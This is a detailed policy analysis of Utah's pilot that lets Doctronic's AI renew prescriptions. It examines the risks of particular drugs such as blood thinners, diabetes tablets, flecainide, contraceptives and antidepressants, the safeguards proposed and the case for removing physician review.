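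According to Perrone, Boyd replied that the system had so far been too cautious and often sent uncontroversial decisions to doctors. That addresses a worry about frequent mistakes better than it addresses Smith's concern, because an AI could escalate dozens of harmless requests and still renew apixaban for a patient with a bleeding ulcer, particularly if the patient doesn't mention black stools. The Utah Medical Board (2026) minutes for May 21 also record Smith saying that an AI's interpretation is only as good as the information it receives, and that patients leave things out, intentionally or not.

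A change in the kidneys is harder still for a patient to report. The usual dose of apixaban for atrial fibrillation is 5 milligrams twice a day. Under the drug's label, patients should take half of that if they meet at least two of these conditions:

- They are 80 or older.
- They weigh 60 kilograms (132 pounds) or less.
- Their creatinine (the kidney test) is at least 1.5 milligrams per deciliter.

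A woman who weighs 58 kilograms therefore needs the lower dose from her 80th birthday, even if she feels no different. The AI could work this out from her ID and a question about her weight, but it would have to escalate the case because it may not change a dose. If she were 76, the correct dose would depend on her creatinine, which she probably doesn't know.

Starting a painkiller is another common change. Petersen and colleagues followed almost 52,000 Danish patients taking anticoagulants for blood clots and reported in 2024 that bleeding was about twice as common while patients were also taking an anti-inflammatory drug, and about four times as common with naproxen. Naproxen and ibuprofen are both on the pilot's list, so a patient could ask the AI to renew one of them and apixaban on the same day.

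Patients having surgery usually stop apixaban or rivaroxaban one to three days beforehand. Renewing either drug in the weeks before an operation isn't dangerous if the patient knows when to stop, and the renewal gives someone a chance to check that they do.

Sometimes the patient no longer needs the drug. Patients usually need about three months of treatment for a clot that follows an operation, and many people with a stent take clopidogrel or ticagrelor alongside aspirin for 6 to 12 months and then stop one of them. Surescripts can show when the patient started the drug, but not when the cardiologist meant the treatment to end. If nobody asks, the patient keeps taking the drug, with an extra risk of bleeding and little benefit.

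### Why refusing a renewal is also dangerous

Apixaban and rivaroxaban lose most of their protective effect within a day or two of the last tablet. Both drugs carry a boxed warning, the most prominent kind on an American label, that stopping early raises the risk of clots, including ones that cause strokes. People who stop an antiplatelet drug soon after receiving a stent can develop a clot inside the stent, which causes a heart attack and is often fatal.

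The severity rule therefore doesn't automatically favor refusal. Suppose a man with atrial fibrillation has two apixaban tablets left on a Friday evening and the AI escalates his request. He is probably safer than if the AI had renewed it alone, provided a physician answers within hours, but if the answer comes on Tuesday, he will have spent several days unprotected. The agreement requires immediate physician attention for urgent cases but sets no response time for other escalated requests.

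Utah's emergency pharmacy rule applies to apixaban, so it could cover the gap. Doctronic could tell patients about the rule whenever it can't renew a blood thinner immediately, though the agreement doesn't require it to.

### The safeguards proposed for blood thinners

The AI office kept blood thinners on the list but proposed stricter conditions for three of them: apixaban, rivaroxaban and clopidogrel. According to the May memorandum, the proposal came from consultation with clinical experts.

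| When | What the memorandum proposed |
|---|---|
| Before every renewal | Questions about bleeding, the nervous system, new drugs and procedures |
| First renewal | A 30-day supply |
| Around day 90 | A physician visit to check kidney function and whether the patient still needs the drug |
| After that | A physician review twice a year |
| Before release of the drug | Current laboratory values on file |

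The bleeding questions cover unusual bruising, black stools, blood in the urine, coughing up blood and cuts that bleed for a long time. The AI would also ask about signs of bleeding inside the skull, whether the patient has recently started aspirin or another anti-inflammatory drug, and any recent or planned invasive procedures. A yes to any of these questions would send the request to a physician.

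These questions would catch many of the changes described above, but only after an ulcer had begun to bleed, since none of them is about stomach pain or past ulcers. Some will also produce false alarms, because people on blood thinners often bruise easily and the iron tablets on the list turn stools black. A physician can sort out such answers in a minute or two, and the extra work seems worth it because a missed bleed can cause severe harm.

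Doctronic's executives may be tempted to reduce that work. Adam Oskowitz, the company's other co-chief executive, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more requests after physicians judged some escalations too cautious. That would be reasonable for cetirizine, but for apixaban, catching one brain bleed would justify a few dozen unnecessary escalations. Any patient who reports sudden weakness or slurred speech needs an ambulance, but the proposal mentions only a physician.

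The memorandum doesn't specify which tests satisfy the laboratory condition, how recent they must be, or whether the condition applies to the first 30-day supply. If it does, a patient with no recent tests could run out of apixaban while waiting to be tested. Allowing the first supply without a test result and requiring one before the second would avoid this.

Two reviews a year would be enough to check most patients' kidneys, but European heart-rhythm specialists recommend more frequent tests when kidney function is poor. They base the interval on creatinine clearance, an estimate of how much blood the kidneys clean each minute. If it is 60 milliliters or less, they divide it by ten to get the number of months between tests. A patient with a clearance of 40 would need a test every four months, so two reviews a year would be too few for some of the people most likely to bleed.

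The memorandum proposes no conditions for renewing ticagrelor or aspirin, the other two blood thinners on the list. Ticagrelor's omission is hard to justify medically. In PLATO, a trial of more than 18,000 people treated for a heart attack or threatened heart attack, 4.5% of those on ticagrelor had a major bleed unrelated to bypass surgery, compared with 3.8% on clopidogrel. As with chlorthalidone, the office may have covered only the drugs that board members had mentioned.

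Aspirin is easier to leave out because anyone can buy it. But Schedule C lists its main use as preventing heart disease, and medical advice on taking it for that purpose has changed. In ASPREE, a trial of 19,114 healthy older people, daily aspirin increased major bleeding by 38% without clearly preventing heart disease. In 2022, the US Preventive Services Task Force advised against starting aspirin for this purpose at 60 or older, and suggested that people already taking it consider stopping at around 75. A renewal request from an 80-year-old who has never had heart trouble would be a good time to discuss stopping.

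As with the rules for steroids and chlorthalidone, it isn't clear which of these safeguards took effect. The FAQ's list of contract changes doesn't include them. At the May 21 meeting, Boyd reviewed the changes his office had made since the board raised its concerns, but the minutes don't describe those changes.

The safeguards will matter most if blood thinners reach phase two, when the AI could send a renewal to the pharmacy before a physician has seen it. Schedule C and Doctronic's page both put the five drugs in a separate category, so they would probably need their own 250 prescriptions first. Counting them separately is better than counting them with allergy tablets, but 250 prescriptions are too few to reveal rare, severe harm. If none of 250 patients were seriously harmed, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.2%, using the standard statistical rule of dividing three by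 the number of cases.

Bleeding unrelated to the AI would make the results even harder to interpret. If 250 patients each took apixaban for 90 days and bled at the rate seen in ARISTOTLE, one or two would have a major bleed even if every renewal decision were correct. One more bleed could be due to chance or a bad renewal. Reviewers would have to examine each case to find out whether anyone had missed a change.

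The agreement requires Doctronic to report any harm from a renewal "of which Participant becomes aware" but sets no deadline. Doctronic might not learn of a bleeding ulcer, for example, if the patient goes to an emergency department where the staff don't know that an AI renewed the prescription. Utah has stricter rules for its pilots that let AI diagnose patients. Companies in those pilots must report a severe adverse event within 24 hours, and physicians then go back to reviewing every case.

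About three months into the pilot, the AI office said it had received no reports of serious safety incidents from Doctronic or the public. When the AI and a physician disagreed, Doctronic rated the possible harm as "minor-to-moderate risk" at most. These ratings usefully separate how serious the disagreements are from how often they occur, but they can't detect a danger that both the AI and the physician missed. The published ratings also don't show how many of the cases involved blood thinners.

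### Diabetes tablets that can lower blood sugar too far

Glipizide and glimepiride, the two sulfonylureas on the list, can start to lower blood sugar too much if a patient loses weight, eats less or develops kidney disease. Low blood sugar first causes shaking and sweating, then confusion and unconsciousness. Older people may fall or crash a car. An episode caused by a sulfonylurea can last more than a day and return after treatment, so hospitals often keep patients for observation. Beta blockers, which many people with diabetes take for their hearts, can hide the early shaking and racing pulse.

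The AI asks whether a drug is working, and these patients may say yes when their dose is too high. For example, a 79-year-old on glimepiride might report that her blood sugar readings have never been lower. An HbA1c of 6% could be a reason to cut her dose, though it would be an excellent result for a younger patient on metformin, which rarely causes low blood sugar by itself. The American Geriatrics Society advised in 2023 that older people generally avoid sulfonylureas as a first or second choice, and that those who need one take a shorter-acting drug such as glipizide rather than glimepiride.

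The May memorandum proposed no special conditions for either drug. It responded to concerns from members of the medical and pharmacy boards about heart-rhythm drugs, bleeding, steroids and diuretics. Yet in Budnitz and colleagues' 2011 study, diabetes tablets contributed to almost as many hospital admissions as antiplatelet drugs, and to far more than diuretics, which accounted for about 1%.

Delaying a renewal is also less dangerous here than with apixaban. Blood sugar usually rises gradually when someone stops a sulfonylurea, so waiting a few days for a physician seldom causes an emergency. The AI could ask whether the patient has skipped meals, lost weight, had shaky or confused spells, or started insulin, and refer the case to a physician if any answer is yes, as the office proposed for blood thinners. The agreement's general questions about side effects and other drugs cover part of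 this, but they depend on the patient connecting a fall or a bad night with a diabetes tablet.

### Flecainide

Flecainide slows the electrical signals that make the heart beat. Doctors prescribe it mainly to prevent atrial fibrillation and other fast rhythms in people whose hearts are otherwise healthy. But it can cause a fatal rhythm in a heart scarred by a heart attack.

Doctors learned this from the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) in the late 1980s. People who survive a heart attack often have extra heartbeats, and those who have many are more likely to die suddenly. Flecainide suppresses the extra beats, so doctors expected it to save lives, and many were already prescribing it.

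The researchers first tried drugs on each patient until they found one that suppressed the extra beats. They then randomly assigned patients to that drug or a placebo. After an average of ten months, 63 of 755 patients (8.3%) on flecainide or the similar drug encainide had died, compared with 26 of 743 (3.5%) on a placebo. The researchers had stopped this part of the trial early because of the deaths.

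The drugs in CAST did what doctors had prescribed them to do, which makes the trial especially relevant to a system that relies on patients' answers. A patient whose palpitations have stopped will tell the AI that flecainide works and causes no side effects. Both statements can be true while the drug is becoming dangerous, because narrowed arteries or a weakening heart may cause only slight breathlessness at first. Cardiologists check for such changes with examinations and electrocardiograms, which record the heart's electrical activity, but the AI can't perform either.

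The trial doesn't show that flecainide is dangerous for people with healthy hearts, and cardiologists still recommend it for them. But a patient can develop heart disease between renewals, which is a problem for the pilot.

The May memorandum attributes the objections to unnamed members of the state's pharmacy and medical boards. Its source is an April article in the trade publication *Exits & Outcomes*, which was based on emails about the pilot. The medical board members' letter that month doesn't mention flecainide or any other drug. The Utah State Board of Pharmacy (2026) put Doctronic on the agenda for its February 24 meeting, but the public notice doesn't show what members said about it.

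The office proposed removing flecainide and, "on the same reasoning, the antiarrhythmic class more broadly". Flecainide was the only specialized rhythm drug ever listed on Schedule C, so the broader exclusion, read narrowly, would have removed nothing else. It would mainly have stopped Doctronic from later adding others, such as amiodarone, sotalol and propafenone.

Pharmacology textbooks use the term more broadly, counting beta blockers, verapamil and diltiazem as antiarrhythmics too. The list includes many of these drugs for high blood pressure. Removing them would have affected far more patients, and people with heart disease who suddenly stop a beta blocker can have chest pain or a heart attack. The office evidently didn't intend to remove them, since flecainide is the only heart drug its FAQ lists as removed.

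The removal probably took effect in June or July. Doctronic's June page still listed flecainide, but in July Perrone reported that "several medications" had been removed from the list, including a drug for irregular heartbeats. So for about six months, patients could ask the AI to renew flecainide, with a physician approving each request.

Under the office's severity rule, flecainide was easier to remove than apixaban would have been. Relatively few people take flecainide, and most of them need regular heart checks anyway. If they miss some doses, their irregular heartbeat usually returns, which can be unpleasant and sometimes needs treatment but is seldom fatal.

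People who take flecainide can still use the AI to renew their other drugs. The antidepressants paroxetine and fluoxetine, both on the list, can raise the level of flecainide in the blood. Many patients take metoprolol or diltiazem with flecainide to keep the heart from racing if the irregular rhythm returns. If a patient asks the AI to renew every drug except metoprolol, that omission could be the most important sign that something has changed.

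## Birth control, antidepressants and risks only the patient can report

No test shows that a woman on birth control pills has started smoking, or that a man on an antidepressant has begun to think about suicide, so the AI, like a doctor, learns these things mainly by asking the patient. Flecainide is different because an electrocardiogram can show that the drug has become dangerous.

### When combined birth control becomes unsafe

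Eight of the listed contraceptives are combined products, which contain both estrogen and a progestin. Estrogen makes blood clot more easily and can raise blood pressure. The danger to most women is small. The Food and Drug Administration has estimated that 3 to 9 in 10,000 women on combined pills develop a clot in a vein each year, compared with 1 to 5 in 10,000 women who are not pregnant and don't take them. Some conditions raise the risk of a clot or stroke much further, and a woman can develop them years after her first prescription.

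In its 2024 criteria, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) rates each contraceptive from 1 to 4 for women with particular conditions. A 1 means no restriction, 2 means the benefits generally outweigh the risks, 3 means the risks usually outweigh the benefits, and 4 means an unacceptable risk.

| Condition | Combined pill, patch or ring | Progestin-only pill |
|---|---|---|
| Migraine with aura | 4 | 1 |
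| Smoking at 35 or older, under 15 cigarettes a day | 3 | 1 |
| Smoking at 35 or older, 15 or more a day | 4 | 1 |
| Blood pressure of 140–159 over 90–99 | 3 | 1 |
| Blood pressure of 160 over 100 or higher | 4 | 2 |
| Past or current clot in a leg or lung | 3 or 4 | 2 |
| First three weeks after giving birth | 4 | 1 or 2 |
| Current breast cancer | 4 | 4 |

A migraine aura is a passing disturbance, often zigzag lines or a blind spot, that usually comes before the headache. In a 2017 study of American insurance claims, Champaloux and colleagues found that the odds of a stroke were about six times as high in women who had migraine with aura and used combined contraceptives as in women with neither. The odds were about three times as high in women who had migraine with aura but didn't use the contraceptives.

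A smoker's rating can rise from 2 to 4 on her 35th birthday. The AI has her date of birth from the identity check, so it only needs to ask whether she smokes and how much. It may also infer high blood pressure from the dispensing record of a woman who renews both lisinopril and a combined pill. The CDC rates combined pills 3 for women with high blood pressure, even when treatment controls it. The label for Xulane, a contraceptive patch, rules it out for women with a body mass index of 30 or more.

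### How accurately women screen themselves

In 2008 Daniel Grossman and colleagues tested whether women can spot these conditions without a clinician. They recruited 1,271 women at a shopping mall and a flea market in El Paso, Texas. Each woman filled in a checklist of contraindications. A nurse practitioner who didn't know her answers then interviewed her and took her blood pressure.

The checklist identified 83% of the women who had a contraindication. When the researchers simply asked whether the pill was safe for them, the women recognized only 56% of cases. Even with the checklist, 6.6% of all the women wrongly concluded that they could take combined pills, mostly because they didn't know they had high blood pressure. About 7% wrongly concluded that they couldn't, usually because they mistook an ordinary headache or migraine for the more dangerous kind.

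A smaller study in the Seattle area (Shotorbani and colleagues, 2006) compared questionnaires from 399 women with their clinicians' assessments. The two agreed more than 90% of the time, and where they differed, the women tended to report more risk factors than the clinicians did.

Some women who get birth control pills from a clinic also have conditions that make the pills risky. In 2011 Grossman and colleagues compared 501 El Paso women who bought pills over the counter in Mexico with 514 who got them from local clinics. About 13% of the first group and 9% of the second had a condition that usually makes the pills' risks outweigh their benefits. The share with a condition that made the pills unacceptably risky didn't differ significantly between the groups.

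These results favor a structured interview like the AI's. But a patient who tells the AI that she smokes may not get her pills, whereas the women in the 2008 study lost nothing by admitting it.

### Blood pressure and age in the pilot

The condition women missed most often was high blood pressure, which an interview can reveal only if someone has measured it. Roughly four in ten American adults with high blood pressure don't know they have it, and young adults are the least likely to know. The agreement doesn't require the AI to ask for a reading when a patient wants a contraceptive or even a blood-pressure drug, though Doctronic's software may ask for one anyway.

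Requiring a recent reading wouldn't force a woman to make an office visit, since CDC guidance accepts one she takes elsewhere, such as at a pharmacy, and reports herself. The AI could ask for the two numbers and the date, and escalate if she has no reading from the past year.

Utah pharmacists can already dispense hormonal contraceptives after a patient completes a self-assessment. Under state guidance, the pharmacist must refuse and refer her to a clinician if her answers suggest that the product is unsafe. The Utah Division of Professional Licensing gives pharmacists a screening questionnaire, a step-by-step procedure and the CDC's chart. The division also signed Doctronic's agreement, which does not require any of these tools.

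The agreement also sets no minimum age, so it would let the AI renew a 16-year-old's antidepressant. The identity check probably keeps out many teenagers, and Doctronic may have its own limit. In Nolla Health's acne pilot, the AI prescribes only creams and other skin treatments, but according to the AI office's FAQ, the system must block or escalate anyone under 18.

The CDC's ratings show that progestin-only pills need much less screening. Norethindrone is the only progestin-only pill on the list. In 2023 the Food and Drug Administration approved another, Opill, for over-the-counter sale with no age limit. Breast cancer still rules these pills out, and both norethindrone and Opill work less reliably if a woman takes a pill more than three hours late.

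Opill also makes it safer for the AI to refuse to renew combined pills. A woman who can't renew hers because she has developed migraine with aura could buy Opill the same day and avoid a gap in contraception. Without that option, refusing could be riskier than renewing for some women, because pregnancy causes more clots than the pill does.

### What an antidepressant renewal should check

Doctronic's list includes 11 antidepressants. Five are SSRIs, the most common type: citalopram, escitalopram, fluoxetine, paroxetine and sertraline. Venlafaxine, desvenlafaxine and duloxetine are SNRIs, which act on two brain chemicals instead of one. Doxepin and nortriptyline are tricyclics, an older type, and bupropion works differently from the rest. The list also includes two other drugs for anxiety, buspirone and hydroxyzine. It excludes antipsychotics such as quetiapine, and lithium, which requires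 regular blood tests.

A patient's mood can worsen even if the dose and the dispensing record stay the same. Clinics often track mood with the PHQ-9, a nine-question form whose last question asks how often the patient has thought about death or self-harm. Gregory Simon and colleagues followed 84,418 outpatients who completed the form and reported in 2013 that about 4% of those who answered "nearly every day" attempted suicide within a year, compared with 0.4% of those who answered "not at all".

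The AI could give this form to every patient who renews an antidepressant. The agreement requires only a "targeted review of symptoms" related to the drug and the condition. A sensible review would cover suicidal thoughts, but the agreement doesn't mention them.

An overdose of nortriptyline or doxepin is far more likely to kill than an SSRI overdose. Doctors therefore often give patients at risk of overdose only a week or two of tablets at a time, but the AI can't supply less than 30 days' worth.

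Antidepressants also carry a boxed warning about suicidal thoughts in people under 25, mainly in the first months of treatment and after a change of dose. In 2009, the Food and Drug Administration's Marc Stone and colleagues analyzed 372 trials with almost 100,000 adults. They found that the drugs seemed to raise the risk in adults under 25, though the estimate was uncertain, and to lower it in those over 65. Most people who ask for a renewal are past the riskiest months. But the agreement doesn't require a minimum time on the drug, so a 19-year-old who started sertraline four weeks ago could qualify for another 90 days.

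Some people who seek help for depression turn out to have bipolar disorder, in which depression alternates with mania or a milder form of it. An antidepressant taken alone can set off mania in these patients. Early signs include needing little sleep, racing thoughts and reckless spending. A patient in that state may feel wonderful and tell the AI the drug is working, so the AI should ask about sleep and energy as well as sadness.

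The May memorandum gives a new bipolar diagnosis as an example of something patients may not volunteer, but the dispensing record could still reveal it. If a patient on sertraline has recently collected lithium or quetiapine for the first time, a clinician may have changed the diagnosis, and the AI should escalate even if the new drug is safe to take with sertraline.

Some drug interactions involve products that don't appear in pharmacy records. St. John's wort, a herbal remedy for low mood, can cause a dangerous excess of serotonin when combined with an SSRI, and it can make birth control pills fail. Bupropion can cause seizures and is contraindicated on its label for anyone who has ever had anorexia or bulimia. People often hide eating disorders, so a general question about new medical conditions may not reveal that history.

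Too much caution about renewals can also do harm, because patients who run out of an antidepressant may have withdrawal symptoms. In a review of 79 studies by Jonathan Henssler and colleagues (2024), about 31% of people who stopped an antidepressant had symptoms such as dizziness, nausea or irritability, compared with 17% of those who stopped a placebo. About 3% of people who stopped an antidepressant had severe symptoms. Venlafaxine and paroxetine are among the hardest to stop, while fluoxetine leaves the body so slowly that stopping it is partly like tapering the dose.

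The original illness can also return. In ANTLER, a British trial of 478 long-term antidepressant users who felt well enough to consider stopping, 56% of those who came off the drug relapsed within a year, compared with 39% of those who stayed on it. Those who came off it reduced their doses gradually, but a patient who runs out of tablets stops suddenly. An AI that escalates a request should therefore make sure the patient has enough to last until a physician answers.

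### Stricter rules for the same drugs at Legion Health

Utah signed its agreement with Legion Health, a psychiatry clinic, in March 2026, five months after its agreement with Doctronic. Legion's AI may renew only 15 psychiatric drugs. TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot* (2026) names 13 of them, 11 of which are also on Doctronic's list. The other two are mirtazapine and trazodone. Utah therefore lets Legion's AI renew trazodone, which Doctronic's list omits without explanation.

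The two pilots differ more in which patients qualify. Legion's patients must have a treatment plan with a licensed psychiatrist and must not have been in a psychiatric hospital in the past year, according to PYMNTS's *Legion Health AI Cleared to Provide Faster Refills for Utah Patients*. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's page on the pilot, *Smarter Psychiatry. Faster Refills. Safer Care*, lists suicidality, severe side effects, signs of mania and pregnancy as triggers for immediate review by a clinician.

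| | Doctronic | Legion Health |
|---|---|---|
| Lithium and antipsychotics | Not on the list | Excluded by name |
| Doxepin and nortriptyline | On the list | Not among the drugs reported |
| Recent change of drug or dose | No rule in the agreement | Patient doesn't qualify |
| Psychiatric hospital stay in the past year | No rule in the agreement | Patient doesn't qualify |
| Reasons to escalate | Complexity, conflicting answers, signs of a drug problem | The same kinds of problem, plus suicidality, mania and pregnancy by name |
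| Check-in with a clinician | After an unstated number of renewals | After ten refills or six months, whichever comes first |

A woman who left a psychiatric hospital last month couldn't renew her sertraline through Legion. She could request it through Doctronic, whose agreement doesn't require the AI to ask specifically about the hospital stay. The AI's question about "new medical events" should prompt her to mention the stay, but she might not consider it a medical event or might prefer not to disclose it.

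Doctronic's agreement requires immediate physician attention for urgent cases, which is stricter than Legion's rule. TechRepublic reported that Legion's urgent reviews should reach a provider's queue within "24 business hours". With eight-hour working days, that would be three working days, far too long for a suicidal patient. But the state promises "immediate review" on its page, so the parties may have meant one business day or less.

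The AI office's comparison of the two pilots describes Legion's as specialized and Doctronic's as focused on primary care. This explains why the drug lists differ but not why the safeguards do, since sertraline carries the same risks whichever company renews it. Utah could have added Legion's limits to Doctronic's agreement after March, but the FAQ's list of contract changes includes no such limits, and the drug-specific conditions in the May memorandum don't cover antidepressants or birth control.

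### Pregnancy

ACE inhibitors such as lisinopril and angiotensin receptor blockers (ARBs) such as losartan carry a boxed warning against use in pregnancy. In the second and third trimesters, these drugs can damage the fetus's kidneys, leave too little fluid around it and cause its death. Their effect earlier in pregnancy is less clear. Thirteen entries on the list contain one of these drugs, counting combination products such as Entresto.

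Most people who take these drugs are men or women past childbearing age, which may be why public debate about the list has largely overlooked pregnancy. But younger women take them too, and about four in ten American pregnancies are unplanned. The May memorandum mentions a recent pregnancy among the facts a patient may not volunteer and notes that a range of drugs can harm a fetus, but it proposes no question or rule to address the risk.

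If a woman renews lisinopril for 90 days and conceives a week later, she will be about 14 weeks pregnant, counted from her last period, when she needs more tablets. That is the start of the stage when the drug is known to do harm, so a pregnancy question at every renewal would come just in time, provided she knows she is pregnant. A warning with each supply would protect her better, because she could call a doctor as soon as she had a positive test.

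Schedule C lists pregnancy as a use for folic acid and infertility as a use for progesterone. A woman who requests either drug along with lisinopril may be pregnant or trying to conceive, and the AI should ask her before it renews the lisinopril. Doctronic's contraindication check could catch the conflict, but only if someone has entered the pregnancy into the software.

A pregnant patient with high blood pressure still needs treatment, because leaving it untreated endangers her and the fetus. Doctors usually switch such patients to labetalol or nifedipine, but the AI can't make the switch, even though both drugs are on the list. The decision is different for antidepressants, because a relapse during pregnancy can be more dangerous than the drug and many women stay on their SSRI. In both cases the AI should escalate promptly, which Legion's agreement requires and Doctronic's leaves to the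 general rules.

Combined contraceptives are most dangerous in the weeks after birth, when a new mother may still have a bottle of the pills she took before she conceived. The label would look valid, and the long gap in her dispensing record might be the only sign that she had been pregnant.

### When patients leave things out

Alan Smith's warning to the medical board that patients leave things out applies to human clinicians too. Two weeks before his warning, the AI office noted in the May memorandum that emergency doctors often see people they have never met and may rely on a pharmacy record or what the patient tells them. The office acknowledged that this has led to prescription errors, particularly for patients on many drugs.

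Andrea Levy and colleagues surveyed two groups of American adults, 4,510 people in all, and reported in 2018 that 81% of one group and 61% of the other had withheld relevant information from a clinician, such as their diet or whether they took their medicine as instructed. Many said they didn't want the clinician to judge or lecture them.

People may be franker with a machine. In a national survey of teenage boys, Charles Turner and colleagues found in 1998 that 5.5% reported sex with another male when answering on a computer, compared with 1.5% on a paper form. Doctronic's AI may not get the full benefit. Its ordinary chatbot is anonymous by default, but a patient who wants a renewal must prove her identity, and she knows her answers will determine whether she gets the drug.

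Whether the AI does worse than a human clinician depends on why the patient left something out. A woman who doesn't mention her migraines because she sees no link to her pill will probably answer a direct question, and software can ask every patient that question. The AI office has received anecdotal reports that the AI takes a more thorough history, according to its status update on the pilot. The AI has a clear advantage in this respect over a doctor who approves renewals from a queue without contacting anyone.

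Better questions won't reveal a risk the patient doesn't know about, such as unnoticed high blood pressure, so somebody has to measure it. A risk the patient deliberately hides is even harder to detect. In a larger 2016 study, Simon and colleagues found that more than a third of suicide attempts in the month after a PHQ-9 were by patients who had answered "not at all" to the question about self-harm. A doctor in the room might notice that such a patient looks exhausted or avoids the question, while the AI has only the typed answers.

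The agreement requires physicians to evaluate the "accuracy of medication history taking" in the first two phases, but a reviewer who reads only the AI's conversation can't see what the patient left out. To measure those omissions, clinicians would have to interview a sample of patients again and take their blood pressure, as the nurse practitioners did in El Paso.

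## Whether a restricted list makes renewal without a doctor safe enough

Once a group of drugs leaves phase one, the AI can send a renewal to the pharmacy before any doctor has seen it. Doctronic and the AI office have defended that plan in several documents, and their case rests on four premises:

1. Many renewals are routine, so a doctor's approval adds little.
2. The list leaves out the riskiest drugs.
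3. Patients who run out of a drug also come to harm.
4. The AI's questions, and its escalation of doubtful cases, catch most of the problems that remain.

Critics accept parts of the first three points. The fourth matters most once doctors are less involved, and it is the one the pilot has begun to test.

### How routine renewals are

Doctronic's proposal describes a routine refill as a "lower risk patient encounter" that regulators could scrutinize less. Two of the pilot's critics partly agree. Bressman (2026), in *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah*, wrote that refilling a stable, long-term drug is certainly less risky than diagnosing disease or performing surgery. Michelle Mello, a Stanford professor of health policy and law, wrote in *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) that many prescriptions for chronic conditions change little over time, and that doctors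 who renew them by email do so without pay.

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) objected in its April letter that "each refill requires reassessment and clinical decision-making," partly because doses may need to change. The board warned that without reassessment, patients may stay on outdated or second-best treatment for months or years.

Taken literally, the board's claim doesn't match how doctors work. A doctor who prescribes 90 tablets with three refills has authorized about a year's supply, and nobody reassesses the patient when she collects the second bottle. Doctronic's proposal cites an American Medical Association article that recommends yearly prescriptions to save doctors two hours a day.

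The board's point is much stronger for renewals. When the year's supply runs out, someone has to decide whether the drug is still right for the patient, and the pilot gives that decision to the AI. The American College of Physicians (2026), which represents specialists in internal medicine, made this narrower case when it wrote to the board in June. It argued that a renewal request can reveal a worsening condition or a complication of the drug, and that the right decision may depend on laboratory results, other illnesses and how reliably the patient takes the medication.

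Nobody can know that a renewal is routine until someone has checked, because a request from a woman with failing kidneys looks the same as one from a woman with healthy kidneys. Doctronic doesn't dispute this, since its AI questions every patient. The disagreement is over whether those questions amount to a reassessment. The Utah Department of Commerce told the board that they do, because the AI must perform an assessment that "mirrors human clinical decision-making".

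Even when the AI renews a prescription correctly, the patient can miss out on other care. Mello pointed out that doctors use the end of a prescription to bring patients in, check on other health problems and offer preventive care. Someone who comes in about blood-pressure tablets may leave with an appointment for an overdue cancer screening. The pilot's cap on repeat renewals partly addresses this concern, but outsiders can't judge how well because the caps are unpublished. Patients without a regular doctor may not be getting such visits anyway.

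### What leaving out the riskiest drugs achieves

The second premise is true of warfarin, insulin and opioids, but less true of apixaban and glimepiride, which the AI can still renew.

A list of drugs also can't account for much of the danger, which depends on the patient. Researchers at Emory University see possible benefits from AI renewal in carefully defined settings, according to the Winship Cancer Institute's *Researchers explore legal and ethical questions raised by Utah AI prescription pilot*. They raise concerns about drugs that may need frequent dose changes and about patients whose health can change quickly. Utah can address the first concern by removing those drugs from the list, but this does little for the second, because an otherwise healthy 45-year-old and a 71-year-old with heart failure may both take lisinopril.

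The AI office's FAQ partly answers this by stating that the pilots have excluded patients whose condition is not stable. But Doctronic's agreement lacks Legion Health's rules on recent hospital stays and dose changes, so its AI has to find out who is stable by asking patients. The second premise therefore depends heavily on the fourth.

### Deaths from missed doses

The AI office supports the third premise with an estimate that links missed medication to about 125,000 American deaths a year. The May memorandum takes the number from *Adherence and health care costs* (Iuga and McGuire, 2014), which is a review of earlier research, mostly on costs, and not the original source. The number was already circulating in the 1990s, before many of today's common drugs existed, and is a poor guide to current deaths from missed medication.

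The claim has also grown stronger as people repeat it. The AI office wrote that missed medication is "associated with" the deaths, but Doctronic's Matt Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that it causes "125,000 preventable deaths".

The difference matters because people who take their tablets reliably tend to be healthier for other reasons. In the Coronary Drug Project, an American trial in men who had survived a heart attack, 15% of the men who took at least 80% of their placebo tablets died within five years, compared with 28% of those who took fewer. The placebo contained no drug, so missed tablets can't explain the higher death rate.

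Pavelle attributed about 30% of the problem to "friction" in getting a prescription. Thirty percent of 125,000 deaths would be 37,500, but his examples included patients who can't afford their medicine as well as those with no refills left. The AI can help the second group if their drug is on the list. It does little for people who forget their tablets or stop because of side effects.

Missed doses can still cause harm. A patient who runs out of apixaban can have a stroke within days, and one who runs out of venlafaxine may have withdrawal symptoms. Nobody has measured how many such gaps in treatment the pilot prevents. In a status update about three months after launch, the AI office wrote that it lacked robust evidence of benefits because it had scheduled most outcome measures for later phases. It had heard anecdotally that patients value the service's round-the-clock hours and support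 for several languages.

The third premise is also a better argument for fast renewals than for renewals without a doctor. In January Pavelle told Fortune that a request almost always takes less than 30 minutes, from the first message to a prescription waiting at the pharmacy. Physicians were reviewing every renewal at the time. If his figure describes real requests from the pilot, patients get most of the speed even when a doctor reviews each renewal.

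Removing the doctor would mainly save the company money and let the service grow. Oskowitz told Fortune that tens of thousands of Utah patients might use it in the first year. If they made 50,000 requests and a doctor spent three minutes on each, the reviews would take 2,500 hours, a little more than one full-time physician's year. The cost of keeping a doctor in the process in Utah therefore looks modest. The saving would be much larger nationally, and Oskowitz has told Perrone that he wants doctors to manage thousands more patients than they can today.

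### Renewals by pharmacists and nurses

Patients already get some drugs without a new decision by a doctor. According to the May memorandum, most states let pharmacists supply a long-term drug when they can't reach the prescriber, while Arizona and Oklahoma allow it only in a declared emergency. Many of these rules are called Kevin's Laws, after Kevin Houdeshell, an Ohio man with type 1 diabetes who died in 2014 after he couldn't renew his insulin over the New Year holiday. Utah's 30-day emergency supply works similarly.

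The AI office cites these rules as a precedent for renewing drugs with limited information. But a pharmacist's 30-day emergency supply only postpones the doctor's decision, because the patient still needs someone to authorize more when it runs out. The AI's renewal replaces that decision. The office conceded that the comparison is "not a complete defense" of the pilot.

Clinics that let nurses or pharmacists handle renewals under a written protocol are a closer match. In a Scottish trial that Christine Bond and colleagues reported in 2000, 3,074 patients either used the ordinary system or collected their long-term drugs from a pharmacist each month. Doctors signed enough prescriptions to last until the patient's next clinical review, and the pharmacist asked a standard set of questions before handing over each monthly supply. The pharmacists found that 12.4% of patients had side effects,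 interactions or trouble taking the drugs as directed. Deaths and emergency hospital admissions were the same in both groups.

A 2016 Cochrane review covered 46 studies in which nurses or pharmacists prescribed with considerable independence, mostly for chronic conditions. Their patients did about as well as doctors' patients on measures such as blood pressure and blood sugar.

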